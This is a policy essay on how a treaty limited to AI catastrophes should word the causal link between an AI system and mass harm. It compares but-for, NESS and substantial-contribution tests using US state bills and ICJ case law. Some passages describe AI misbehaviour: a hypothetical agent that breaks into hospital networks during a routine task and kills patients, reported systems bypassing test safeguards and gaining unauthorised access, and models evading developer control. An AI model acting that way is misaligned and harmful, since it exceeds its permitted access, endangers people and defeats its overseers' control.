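# Causation and marginal uplift standards for AI-enabled catastrophic harm

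## What a treaty must say about the link between an AI system and a catastrophe

A catastrophe-only agreement is an international agreement that covers only AI harms above a very high threshold, such as mass deaths. Lesser harms, such as biased hiring software or a chatbot that defames someone, are left to each country's own law. The agreement's definition of the harms it covers needs a causal link clause, which is the wording that connects the AI system to the harm, such as "caused by" or "materially enabled by". AI systems are now so common that somebody planning a mass killing will probably have used one for something, if only to translate a message. The clause determines whether that use is enough to bring the killing under the agreement.

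The wording also matters long before any disaster, because a state that joins the treaty takes on duties regarding the AI systems the definition covers. Its officials will want to know in advance which companies, models and incidents fall under it.

### Why limit an agreement to catastrophes

A narrow AI treaty would require states to give up less control over their own affairs than a broad one. Governments compete over AI, use it in their armed forces and disagree about speech, privacy and labour, so a treaty on all of AI would give each of them a say in matters that the others regard as their own. They disagree less about preventing mass death. *A proposed scheme for international diplomacy on AI governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a treaty organisation whose main aim would be to prevent global catastrophes from AI. Its members would commit only to transparency and cooperation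 within that scope, and would not have to share resources. It argues that governments would find compromise easier because the risk is distant. That may be so, but a distant risk also makes the benefit of joining look small, so governments could just as easily delay.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a similarly narrow treaty. The paper leaves out what it calls systemic risks, such as harm to the labour market and global inequality. In its announcement of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, Existential Risk Observatory describes a treaty about loss of control over AI, with each member state responsible for enforcement on its own territory, including any pause in development. The group leaves mass unemployment, extreme inequality and climate to possible later work, perhaps a separate framework convention.

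A treaty on a narrow subject can still impose heavy duties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement aimed at a single catastrophe. Under the terms in MIRI's *Summary*, anyone who trains a model above a set size would have to report code and data to an international monitoring body, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the training run. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities. The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists among its drawbacks the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that verification leaks sensitive information. How much sovereignty a narrow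 agreement preserves therefore depends both on how few events and systems it covers and on what it requires of states before anything has gone wrong. The causal link clause affects both, because a duty to prevent "AI-caused catastrophes" extends to every system that could cause one as the clause defines it.

### What international texts contain so far

No binding agreement confined to AI catastrophes appears to exist as of early December 2026, and the recent political statements contain no clause on causation that a drafter could copy. In September, the leaders of some twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". *Singapore proposes a UN framework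 convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the statement as a call for binding oversight, but the statement does not use the word "binding" or define catastrophe. The UN framework convention that Singapore proposes would cover more than catastrophes, since the risks its foreign minister listed to the General Assembly included pervasive political and socio-economic disruption.

The newest text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), comes closer to the subject. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The policymakers among the signatories recognise a need for legal frameworks that clarify accountability "in case of large-scale damages", including damage that crosses borders. They do not say how large the damage must be, or how an AI system must relate to it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in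 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak.

Neither the United States nor China signed either statement. The two governments have agreed with each other on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, though Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Two governments can discuss incidents without defining them, but they may need a definition if they disagree about whether one has happened.

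The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is not limited to catastrophes. Scholefield and colleagues found that most of the treaties researchers have proposed are based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and they apply regardless of whether the model is linked to any harm.

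Drafters who want causal wording must therefore borrow most of it from domestic law, especially that of US states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers nine frameworks for the most capable AI models, six of which are state laws or bills. Drafters can also take a little wording from AI companies' own safety policies.

### The parts of a definition

A legal definition of an AI catastrophe usually specifies the size of the harm, the required causal link, the actors it covers and the exclusions. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes all four.

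| Part | What drafters must settle | Wording or rule in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | How much death, injury or loss counts, and over what period | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Causal link clause | How the AI system must relate to the harm | "materially contribute to" |
| Actors covered | Whose conduct matters | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
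| Exclusions | What stays outside even if the rest fits | Among others, certain publicly accessible information and lawful federal activity |

Most public debate is about the size of the harm, probably because a number is easy to grasp. The numbers vary widely. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while under the European Union's AI Act the death of one person can be a "serious incident". It also matters whether a threshold requires both deaths and damage or only one of them. CSIS summarises the American bills as requiring more than 50 to 100 deaths "and" more than $1 billion in damage, but California's SB 53 says "or". A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and killed nobody would meet the threshold in SB 53 but not the one in CSIS's summary.

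Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that there is no rigorous justification for setting the threshold at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. A company or state could argue for a higher number to escape the stricter rules. I would not give this objection too much weight, since every legal threshold is arbitrary at the margin.

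 A negotiated number, once fixed, at least gives everyone the same line to check against.

A death toll measures the size of a disaster but doesn't show what part AI played in it. Suppose 5,000 people die in a war in which both armies used AI to plan their supply routes. A definition based only on the death toll would count that war as an AI catastrophe. Kasirzadeh gives other examples of indirect causes: an arms race that AI sets off, misinformation that gradually breaks down trust in institutions, and the effect of AI's energy use on the climate. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded most of these because it covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh considers that too narrow. The policy's wording is also a poor fit for cases where several models, each harmless alone, cause the damage together. Changing the number of deaths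 required would not resolve this dispute, because it is about how AI must be linked to the harm.

### Cause, responsibility and proof

Lawyers separate two questions that everyday speech combines under the word "cause". Factual cause is whether the AI system played a part in bringing about the harm, and whether it was the kind of part the clause requires. The extent of responsibility is how far along the chain of consequences legal responsibility should extend. Suppose an AI navigation system fails, a ship blocks a canal, grain does not arrive, and months later people in a distant country starve. The failure is a factual cause of the famine. Whether the developer should answer for the deaths is a separate question, which courts usually approach through foreseeability and remoteness. Foreseeability is whether a reasonable person in the developer's position could have expected harm of that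 kind. Remoteness is whether the harm is too far from the conduct, in time or in the number of steps between them, for it to be fair to hold the developer responsible.

Treaty drafters have some freedom that a judge in a damages case lacks. They can use the causal link clause only to define what the agreement covers, and deal with responsibility in a separate article or leave it to national courts. A loose factual link would then be enough to bring an event under the agreement for reporting or joint investigation, without making anyone pay damages. Drafters can also address both questions in one definition, as California's legislators did when they limited "catastrophic risk" to risks that are "foreseeable and material".

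A treaty must also set the burden and standard of proof. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the link is not shown. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In common-law countries, it is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. If investigators think it equally likely that a model did or did not make the difference in an attack, the party with the burden loses under a "more likely than not" standard.

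Proposals for AI treaties differ over who should carry the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove models dangerous, so he recommends tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" instead. Kasirzadeh takes a similar position on the most capable models, based on the precautionary principle, under which those who propose a risky activity must show that it is not harmful. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

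### Past harm and future risk

Officials can apply the same clause when forecasting a disaster or investigating one that has happened. The words "materially contribute" in SB 53 serve both purposes. The law defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of what a developer's activity "will materially contribute to", and developers must assess that risk in advance. They must also report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm that results when such a risk materialises.

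Investigating an attack and assessing a model before release call for different evidence. After an attack, investigators want to know what difference the model made to those particular attackers, and they may have the attackers' messages and a log of what the model supplied. Before a release, an official has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is with and without the model, across everyone who might misuse it. A clause that works tolerably in one setting can fail in the other. "Would not have happened without the model" has a fairly clear meaning for a past event, but for a future one it has to become a comparison of probabilities. Among recent diplomatic texts, the Paris Declaration's accountability for "large-scale damages" concerns harm already done, while the capability thresholds in the September call would bring states together beforehand. Assessing models before release matters more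 for an agreement meant to prevent catastrophe, because compensation cannot make up for thousands of deaths.

### Five cases

The five hypothetical cases below show how the causal tests differ. In each, the harm exceeds whatever threshold the agreement sets.

- Case A. A man with no scientific training wants to kill a great many people. Every fact he needs is public, but the facts lie scattered across sources that he would not know how to find or fit together. A model guides him through them, and his attack succeeds.
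- Case B. A skilled team would have carried out its attack without AI in two years' time and killed about 1,000 people. With a model's help it acts after six months and kills 3,000.
- Case C. Three developers in three countries offer equally capable models. An attacker uses one of them, and either of the others would have served just as well.
- Case D. A company gives an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, a routine piece of business. Nobody asks it to attack anything. In the course of the work it breaks into hospital networks and disables them, and patients die.
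- Case E. An attacker who already has the knowledge, the materials and the accomplices uses a model only to translate messages and keep a schedule.

Case D has a partial precedent. The leaders who signed the September call referred to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but they did not mention any deaths.

### Four positions

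Drafters can choose among four approaches to the link.

- But-for causation: the agreement applies only if the catastrophe would not have happened without the AI system.
- Substantial contribution: the agreement applies if the AI system played a significant part in bringing about the harm, whether or not the harm would have happened anyway.
- Marginal uplift: the agreement applies if the AI system increased an actor's ability to cause the harm over a stated baseline, meaning the information, tools and skills assumed to be available without it.
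- No causal test: the agreement applies to AI systems with certain capabilities, or to certain kinds of assistance, and nobody has to connect them to a particular catastrophe.

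## But-for causation: no catastrophe without the AI system

Under a but-for test, investigators ask whether the catastrophe would have happened without the AI system. If it would not have, the system is a but-for cause and the agreement applies; otherwise, the agreement does not apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained such a test.

Some of the five cases are easy to sort with the but-for test. The patients in case D would not have died without the agent, so their deaths fall under the agreement. The attackers in case E could have hired a translator, so their attack is an ordinary crime for national police. Case A falls under the agreement as long as nobody and nothing else would have guided the untrained man.

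### The case for the test

Judges already know how to apply a but-for test, so a minister could defend it in parliament without first explaining a new legal concept. Common-law courts start from it, and civil lawyers call it *conditio sine qua non*, a condition without which the harm would not have happened. Courts in some European countries apply the test strictly and, as Krupa-Lipińska explains, require a claimant to connect the damage to one identified wrongdoer, who then pays for all of it.

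The but-for test also keeps routine uses of AI out of the agreement. If two armies planned their supply routes with AI but would have fought the war without it, the agreement would not apply. Governments worried about giving up too much will probably care most about this exclusion.

Fairness also supports requiring but-for causation. Suppose a state fails to control a dangerous model and an attacker uses it, but exactly the same people would have died without it. The state broke its promise, but compensation is supposed to put victims where they would have been without the wrong, and these victims would have died anyway. A similar argument applies to prevention, because controls on AI can only avert catastrophes that depend on AI.

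The but-for test excludes help that made no difference, but it includes every condition that did, however remote. An attack might not have happened without the factory that made the chips or the teacher who taught the attacker to read. Drafters who adopt the test therefore still need a limit on responsibility, such as foreseeability or remoteness.

### What the International Court of Justice requires

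The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, awards compensation only for an injury that has "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" with a state's unlawful conduct. Roughly, "certain" concerns whether the conduct made a difference, and "direct" concerns how remote the injury is.

The court applied this formula in its 2007 Bosnia Genocide judgment. Bosnian Serb forces, which had close political, military and financial links with Serbia, had murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The judges held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. That duty requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. Whether those means would have worked was irrelevant to whether Serbia had breached the duty. The judges observed that this is generally hard to prove,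 and that several states, each doing its duty, might together have prevented a genocide that one state could not have prevented alone.

When deciding compensation, the International Court of Justice did ask the but-for question: whether the genocide "would in fact have been averted" if Serbia had complied. Nobody had shown that it would, so the court awarded no money for the failure to prevent the genocide and treated a formal declaration as the appropriate remedy.

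An AI treaty could separate breach from compensation in the same way. A state that neglected to supervise its developers would be in breach whether or not supervision would have saved anyone, but it would owe compensation only if supervision would have saved lives. Drafters should not, however, copy the court's rule that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, because under that rule a state could not be in breach until people had died.

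The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda argued about the but-for test in a dispute over reparation. Between 1998 and 2003, Uganda had fought unlawfully on Congolese territory, occupied the district of Ituri and backed rebels elsewhere. The DRC wanted the test because it was broad, and argued that Uganda owed reparation for all damage that would not have occurred without its wrongful acts, even where other people's acts came in between. Uganda answered that a but-for link was not enough.

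In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), the International Court of Justice kept its own causation formula but added that the link required "may vary depending on the primary rule violated", meaning the duty that the state broke. The court rejected the DRC's claim to 45 per cent of all the war damage, a share meant to match the territory under Ugandan influence. But it also held that concurrent causes did not by themselves free Uganda from paying. When several actors cause an injury, the court may require one of them to repair all of it or divide responsibility among them.

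For occupied Ituri, however, the court required Uganda to show that a particular injury was not caused by its failures as an occupying power. Uganda cited the Bosnia judgment in objection, but the court replied that the earlier case had not concerned an occupation. A state that hosts an AI developer is not an occupying power, so the ordinary rule would probably apply, and the claimant would have to prove the causal link unless the treaty provided otherwise.

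In July 2025 the court returned to causation in its advisory opinion on climate change, separating responsibility from reparation more sharply than before. A state is responsible if it breaks an obligation, whether or not harm follows, and causation of damage matters only when somebody claims reparation. The judges described two steps for reparation. The first is whether human-caused climate change lies behind an event or trend, which science can often answer. The second is how far the damage is due to a particular state or group of states, which a court must decide case by case. In *State Responsibility and the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Niklas Reetz calls this treatment "confident yet cursory" because the judges did not explain how to share responsibility among many states. He adds that the duty to stop wrongful conduct does not depend on proof of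 harm.

The two steps apply fairly well to AI. Investigators could first ask whether the catastrophe would have happened without any AI, and then which developer or state should be held responsible. The evidence would be much weaker, though, because climate scientists can compare long records of heatwaves and floods, while investigators of an AI-assisted attack would have only that attack to study. Trials that measure how much AI helps people could provide some of the missing evidence, if their results can be turned into a probability for a single case.

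*Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, argues that foreseeability of injury is a better standard for reparation than directness. A foreseeability standard would often help claimants in AI cases, since developers who must assess catastrophic risks in advance will have written down what they foresaw. But it would not settle whether the model made any difference to the harm.

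### When another model would have served

Case C is the hardest for the but-for test. If the attacker uses the first of the three models, that model is not a but-for cause, because without it he would have used the second company's model and killed the same people. If he uses the second model, its developer can point to the first or the third. The defence works for whichever company supplied the help, even though there would have been no attack if none of the three models had existed.

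The result is perverse as well as unfair. The agreement covers an attack if only one company has released a dangerous model, but not if two competitors have released similar ones, although the second release makes the world more dangerous. Each state can then excuse being lax by pointing out that other states are lax too.

This is a problem of overdetermination, which in the strict sense means that two or more causes were each enough to produce the harm. Plakokefalos, in *Causation in the law of state responsibility and the problem of overdetermination*, uses the word more broadly, for any harm to which several causes contribute. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, illustrate the strict sense with a hypothetical in which the United States and Iraq bomb the same Syrian hospital at the same moment. Either attack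 alone would have destroyed the hospital, so each government could say that it would have been destroyed anyway. Nollkaemper and colleagues conclude that the but-for test does not help in such cases.

Case C differs slightly from the hospital case because the attacker used only one of the three models. The cases would match if he had asked all three the same question and received the same usable answer from each. The but-for test fails in both versions of Case C.

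A defender of the test can reasonably reply that investigators should be more careful about what they take away. In the Bosnia judgment, the judges compared what happened with what would have happened if Serbia had met its obligations. A treaty could require investigators to imagine that *every* party had met its obligations. In case C, all three states would then have restrained their developers, the attacker would have found no model to help him, and the but-for link would hold.

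This works only if all three countries have joined and no equally capable open-weight model is already available for anyone to download. Otherwise, member countries can again claim that their compliance would have changed nothing. Since neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris Declaration, drafters cannot assume that every important developer will be in a member state. They would also have to decide whether to include rival models in the baseline.

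The standard could instead read "without AI systems" rather than "without the AI system", so that investigators remove all of them at once. That deals with case C regardless of who has joined. But people now use AI to search, translate and write software, so a world without it is hard to reconstruct. Even the attackers in case E might have struggled in that world if they had come to depend on AI for all their messages.

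### What counts as "the harm"

Case B raises a different difficulty. With the model, the skilled team kills 3,000 people after six months. Without it, the team would have killed about 1,000 after two years, so it is unclear whether the harm would have happened anyway.

If "the harm" means any attack by this team, it would have happened without the AI system, so the agreement does not apply. If it means an attack that kills 3,000 people in the sixth month, it would not have happened without the system, so the agreement applies. The facts are the same under both descriptions. Someone could also count only the 2,000 additional deaths, which makes sense for compensation but is awkward for deciding whether the agreement covers the attack at all.

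The size threshold can also change the answer. Suppose the agreement defines a catastrophe as an attack that kills at least 2,000 people. Without the model, this team would have killed fewer than 2,000, so the catastrophe depended on AI. With a threshold of 500, there would have been a catastrophe either way. Two delegations negotiating the death toll could therefore change the causal test without realizing it until later.

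There is a good argument for the more exact description. Killing someone is murder even though the victim would have died eventually, because criminal law treats killing as shortening a life. An attack that comes eighteen months early shortens many lives. The delay would also have given the police eighteen months to find the team. In this case, the later attack would have gone ahead by stipulation, but real investigators could rarely be so sure.

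The Naulilaa arbitration, which Nollkaemper and colleagues discuss, gives some support to counting acceleration as a causal effect. Portugal claimed for losses that occurred because it had to respond hastily to a German offensive against one of its colonies. The tribunal held in 1930 that the German aggression had made Portugal speed up and redirect its forces, and it treated the damage as the combined effect of both. However, a state rushing a counter-offensive is very different from a model shortening an attacker's preparations.

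However, too exact a description makes the test useless. If the harm is an attack at 10.04 on a particular Tuesday, a model that kept the attackers' calendar may well be a but-for cause, and the agreement would cover case E. Drafters need a description in between, such as "a catastrophe of comparable scale within the following two years". That wording covers case B, because 1,000 deaths are not comparable to 3,000. The terms "comparable" and "two years" are somewhat arbitrary, but negotiators can at least argue about them openly before any catastrophe happens.

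### Repairing the test

Legal theorists have a more thorough solution to overdetermination, the NESS test, which stands for a necessary element of a sufficient set. It drops the requirement that the harm could not have happened without the cause. Instead, investigators proceed as follows:

1. They list the conditions that were actually present.
2. They pick out a set of those conditions that was together enough to produce the harm.
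3. They remove the AI system's contribution from that set. If what remains is no longer enough, the system is a cause.

A condition *c* is a NESS cause of a harm *H* if some set *S* of actual conditions includes *c* and is sufficient for *H*, but is not sufficient without *c*. The but-for test removes *c* from everything that was present, including any back-up causes, whereas the NESS test removes it only from *S* and so leaves the back-ups out of the comparison.

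In an example from Nollkaemper and colleagues, fifteen states pollute the sea enough to wipe out a species, and five more pollute it as well. Suppose, for simplicity, that all twenty pollute equally and that it takes fifteen to kill the species. If any one state had not polluted, the other nineteen would still have killed the species, so none of the twenty is a but-for cause. Under the NESS test, however, all twenty count as causes, because each can be grouped with fourteen others whose pollution would not be enough without it. The rationale is that a state should not escape responsibility merely because others contributed to the same injury.

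The same reasoning settles case C. The attacker's intention, his materials and the first model's guidance were together enough to cause the harm, but the intention and materials were not enough without the guidance. The second and third models gave no guidance, so they were not part of what actually happened. Of the three models, only the first is a cause, as most people would say without any theory.

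The NESS test is much less clear than the but-for test. For bombs and pollution, physics and chemistry can show which combinations are sufficient. No comparable science shows which combination of knowledge, anger and opportunity is enough to make a person attack, so investigators would be relying on their own judgement, even though the test sounds technical. The NESS test also counts small contributions as causes. If the team in case E relied on translated messages to coordinate, the translations were a necessary element of the plan it carried out, and the translation model counts as a cause even if the team could easily have found another translator. A drafter who wants to exclude such help needs a further rule about how large a contribution must be. The principles that Nollkaemper and colleagues propose include such a rule for reparation, with an exception for a state whose contribution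 was negligible.

A shorter fix is to keep the but-for test and add a rule that when two or more causes were each enough to produce the harm, each of them counts. Non-lawyers can understand this rule, and it deals with the bombed hospital. It fits AI less well, because a model cannot usually kill thousands of people by itself. Someone has to obtain materials and use them, so the rule, read literally, would almost never apply to an attack by a human being. Drafters could add "together with the other circumstances", but that brings back the NESS test's sufficient sets and the arguments about what goes into them. They would also have to say whether an unused model can be one of the "causes", because if it cannot, the developer in case C keeps its defence.

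The table shows how the five cases come out under two readings of the but-for test and under the NESS test.

| Case | But-for: any attack or incident of this kind | But-for: this scale and time | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrained man | Yes, if he had no other model or helper | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| B: faster, larger attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| C: three equal models | No | No | Yes, for the model he used |
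| D: autonomous agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E: translation and scheduling | No | Probably not | Yes, if the plan relied on that help |

### "Caused by" in the ARCH Act

Legislators often avoid these choices by writing "caused by" and leaving judges to interpret it. For example, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for American state legislatures published in July 2026, does not define "caused". The bill would make developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. It defines catastrophic harm as harm "caused by an AI model" that results in at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

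Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims must still prove causation. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when they cannot get the evidence inside a developer's offices. They will have similar trouble proving causation, since the developer may hold the only complete log of its model's responses to an attacker.

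The summary gives "helping develop a bioweapon" as an example of how frontier AI can cause mass casualties. The bill leaves open whether a model that helps an attacker has "caused" the deaths. A state court would probably begin with the but-for test and whatever exceptions its own case law allows. That might be enough in case A, but in case B the court would first have to decide which harm it was asking about. The same uncertainty affects which models the bill covers, because a "frontier AI model" must be "capable of causing" harm on this scale. A developer could argue that its model is capable only of helping people who cause harm, and so falls outside the bill. I doubt many judges would accept this, given the bill's stated purpose, but the bill could have ruled it out with a few more words.

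The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a companion bill, directs courts to consider whether developers tested a model's capacity to "cause or materially contribute to" death and other serious harm. Its liability clause is narrower, and makes a company pay only to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to it.

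The ARCH Act handles proximate cause differently. It defines a "chain of development" as the frontier developers whose work contributed to the capabilities or configuration that led to the harm. The chain can include the company that trained the original model, another that fine-tuned it and whoever released the weights. A company is excluded only if its contribution was so remote that "no reasonable factfinder" could call it a proximate cause. This test is easy for a claimant to meet, but it covers only the link between a developer and the model, and the phrase "caused by" still governs the link between the model and the deaths.

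Every company in the chain is jointly and severally liable, so a victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. That company can then claim a share from the others according to their causal contributions. This works well when several companies have worked on a model, because victims don't have to work out which one added the dangerous capability.

It does not help in case C. The three rival developers built separate models, so they belong to separate chains, and the two whose models the attacker did not use owe nothing. The third can still argue that its model made no difference. If a court accepts that argument, the victims recover nothing under the Act. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable across the industry, but only for catastrophic damages beyond what an individual firm can pay. A plaintiff would still have to prove causation first.

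The bill makes a developer that releases model weights liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm caused by any use of them, or by any model derived from them, within five years. The general clause, which covers "all catastrophic harm", has no such limit. It is unclear whether the open-weight rule is meant to extend liability to derived models or to give open-weight developers a defence that their competitors lack. In either case, foreseeability only limits which harms a developer is responsible for, and the claimant must still show that the model caused the harm.

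A state legislature can leave "caused by" undefined because its courts have case law to fill the gap. Treaty drafters have less to rely on. Nollkaemper and colleagues find that international law prescribes no specific test of causation. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, accepted that the causal link need not be the same for every breach, in a commentary that Strasbourg Observers quotes. Drafters can therefore define the link themselves. If they do not, national courts could reach different results when applying "caused by". One court might apply a strict but-for test and release the developer in case C, while another might treat the model that the attacker actually used as a cause.

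## Substantial contribution: the AI system played a significant part

A substantial contribution test requires only that the AI system played a significant part in the harm. The main argument for it is that mass harm nearly always has several causes. An attack that kills thousands takes money, materials, knowledge and accomplices, and the attackers could often have found a substitute for any one of them. In case C, the company whose model guided the attacker is released under the but-for test. Under a substantial contribution test, only what the model did matters, and the agreement applies because the model supplied the guidance. Case B is also simpler under this test, because a model that brought the attack forward and tripled the deaths played a significant part, however one describes "the harm".

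Evidence of a substantial contribution is also easier to find. Investigators can use logs to see what information an attacker got from a model, and his notes to see which parts he used. They would largely be guessing about what he would have done without the model.

Most people already judge accomplices this way. A chemist who knowingly sells poison to a murderer is still to blame even if another shop would have sold it. The drawback of the test is that the agreement will sometimes cover a catastrophe that controls on the model could not have prevented.

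### "Materially enabled" and "materially contribute"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered certain grave harms "caused or materially enabled by" a large AI model. These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill's first version instead covered harms that would have been much harder to cause without the model. The legislature passed the final version in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

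The ARCH Act's bare "caused by" leaves open the argument that the attacker caused the deaths and the model only helped him. Under SB 1047, helping could be enough, because the bill included the words "or materially enabled". But "enabled" can mean either "made possible" or "made easier". Under the first meaning, a model enables an attack only when the attacker could not have carried it out otherwise, which is close to the but-for test. The second meaning covers far more. The bill defined neither "enabled" nor "materially".

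Under SB 1047, the model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, and the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model also had to have done so. The second requirement protected a developer whose model was involved in a disaster for reasons unrelated to the developer's actions.

SB 53 uses "materially contribute" instead. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it is the developer's activity that must materially contribute to the deaths or damage. The model, for its part, must be doing one of three things in the incident:

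- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Contribute" is broader than "enable", since a person can contribute to something that was already possible. But the list makes SB 53 narrower in other ways. Suppose a hacker uses a model's precise instructions to shut down a power grid, directing every step himself. SB 1047 expressly covered a model that provided such instructions. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight, so it probably wouldn't cover this attack, however much the model contributed.

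SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude some harm that a model does in combination with other software, but they define the exclusion differently. SB 1047 excluded the harm if the model had not materially contributed to "the other software's ability" to cause or enable it. SB 53 excludes it if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Suppose attackers connect a general-purpose model to a specialised program that designs a toxin, and the model works out how to make and disperse it. Read literally, SB 1047 excludes the general-purpose model, because it added nothing to the program's ability to design toxins. Under SB 53, the model's help with making and dispersing the toxin counts. A treaty should follow SB 53 here, because AI agents now routinely work through other programs.

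The SB 53 exclusion, though, refers to harm "caused by" a model that did not "materially contribute" to it, so a model can apparently be a cause without being a material contributor. SB 1047 used "materially enabled" to cover models that might not count as causes. A drafter who borrowed phrases from both bills could therefore use "caused" to mean something weaker than material contribution in one sentence and something stronger than material enablement in the next.

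### A contribution test inside a risk test

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activity will materially contribute to a disaster. The developer therefore has to estimate both how likely a catastrophe involving its model is and how large a part its own activity would play.

The level of risk and the size of the model's contribution can differ widely. Suppose a company sees a one-in-ten chance that its model will give trivial help to an attack that kills 60 people. The risk is high but the contribution is not material, so the definition does not apply. Now suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance each year that the model will give decisive help to an attack that kills five million. The contribution would be very large, and the average toll is five deaths a year, but it is unclear under the statute whether so small a chance is a "material"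 risk. American securities law judges whether a possible merger is material by weighing both its probability and its size. A court that did the same here would probably treat the second risk as material, while one that looked at probability alone would not.

The word "foreseeable" further narrows both the definition of catastrophic risk and the duty to report harm when such a risk materialises. If a model contributes to 5,000 deaths by a route that nobody could reasonably have expected, no catastrophic risk in the statutory sense has materialised. A separate category of reportable incident covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. It requires neither foreseeability nor a minimum number of victims, and it may well cover the agent in case D that breaks into hospital networks.

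It makes sense to require developers to test only for foreseeable dangers, since nobody can test for a danger that nobody has imagined. But a disaster should be investigated even if nobody foresaw it. Other states have the most to learn from routes to harm that everyone missed, so a treaty should remove the foreseeability requirement from its reporting rules.

How precise the wording must be also depends on its legal consequences. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to assess risks, publish their methods and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company that is unsure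 whether a risk counts can describe it anyway with little difficulty, but it has much more reason to dispute the meaning of "materially" when the result may be a ban on its product.

### What international law requires of a helper

International lawyers have long had to decide how much help makes a state or a person responsible for someone else's wrong. The general rule between states is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which makes a state responsible for aiding another state's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been unlawful had it committed the act itself. The International Court of Justice treated the article as customary law in the Bosnia judgment.

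Under the commission's commentary, it is enough that the aid "contributed significantly" to the act, even if it was not essential. Moynihan's (2016) *Aiding and Assisting*, a Chatham House paper for governments, gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a state lends an airbase where another state's aircraft refuel on their way to an unlawful attack. The contribution appears significant because the aircraft would have found it much harder to reach the target without the base. In the second, a state gives a foreign police force ten jeeps for traffic duty, which frees the force's other jeeps for use in human rights abuses. Moynihan doubts that this is enough, because if it were, states could hardly help each other build up their police.

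A later passage of the commentary says that assistance may have contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan finds this at odds with "significantly" and thinks the higher threshold should prevail, partly because the commission used it again in 2011. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the later passage is about compensation and "minor degree" refers to the injury suffered. The commission also returns to something like the but-for test in that passage, so the helper does not have to compensate for the wrongful act itself if it "would clearly have occurred in any event".

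If an AI treaty used significant contribution to decide coverage and a but-for test to decide compensation, it would apply in case C, but the victims might still get no compensation.

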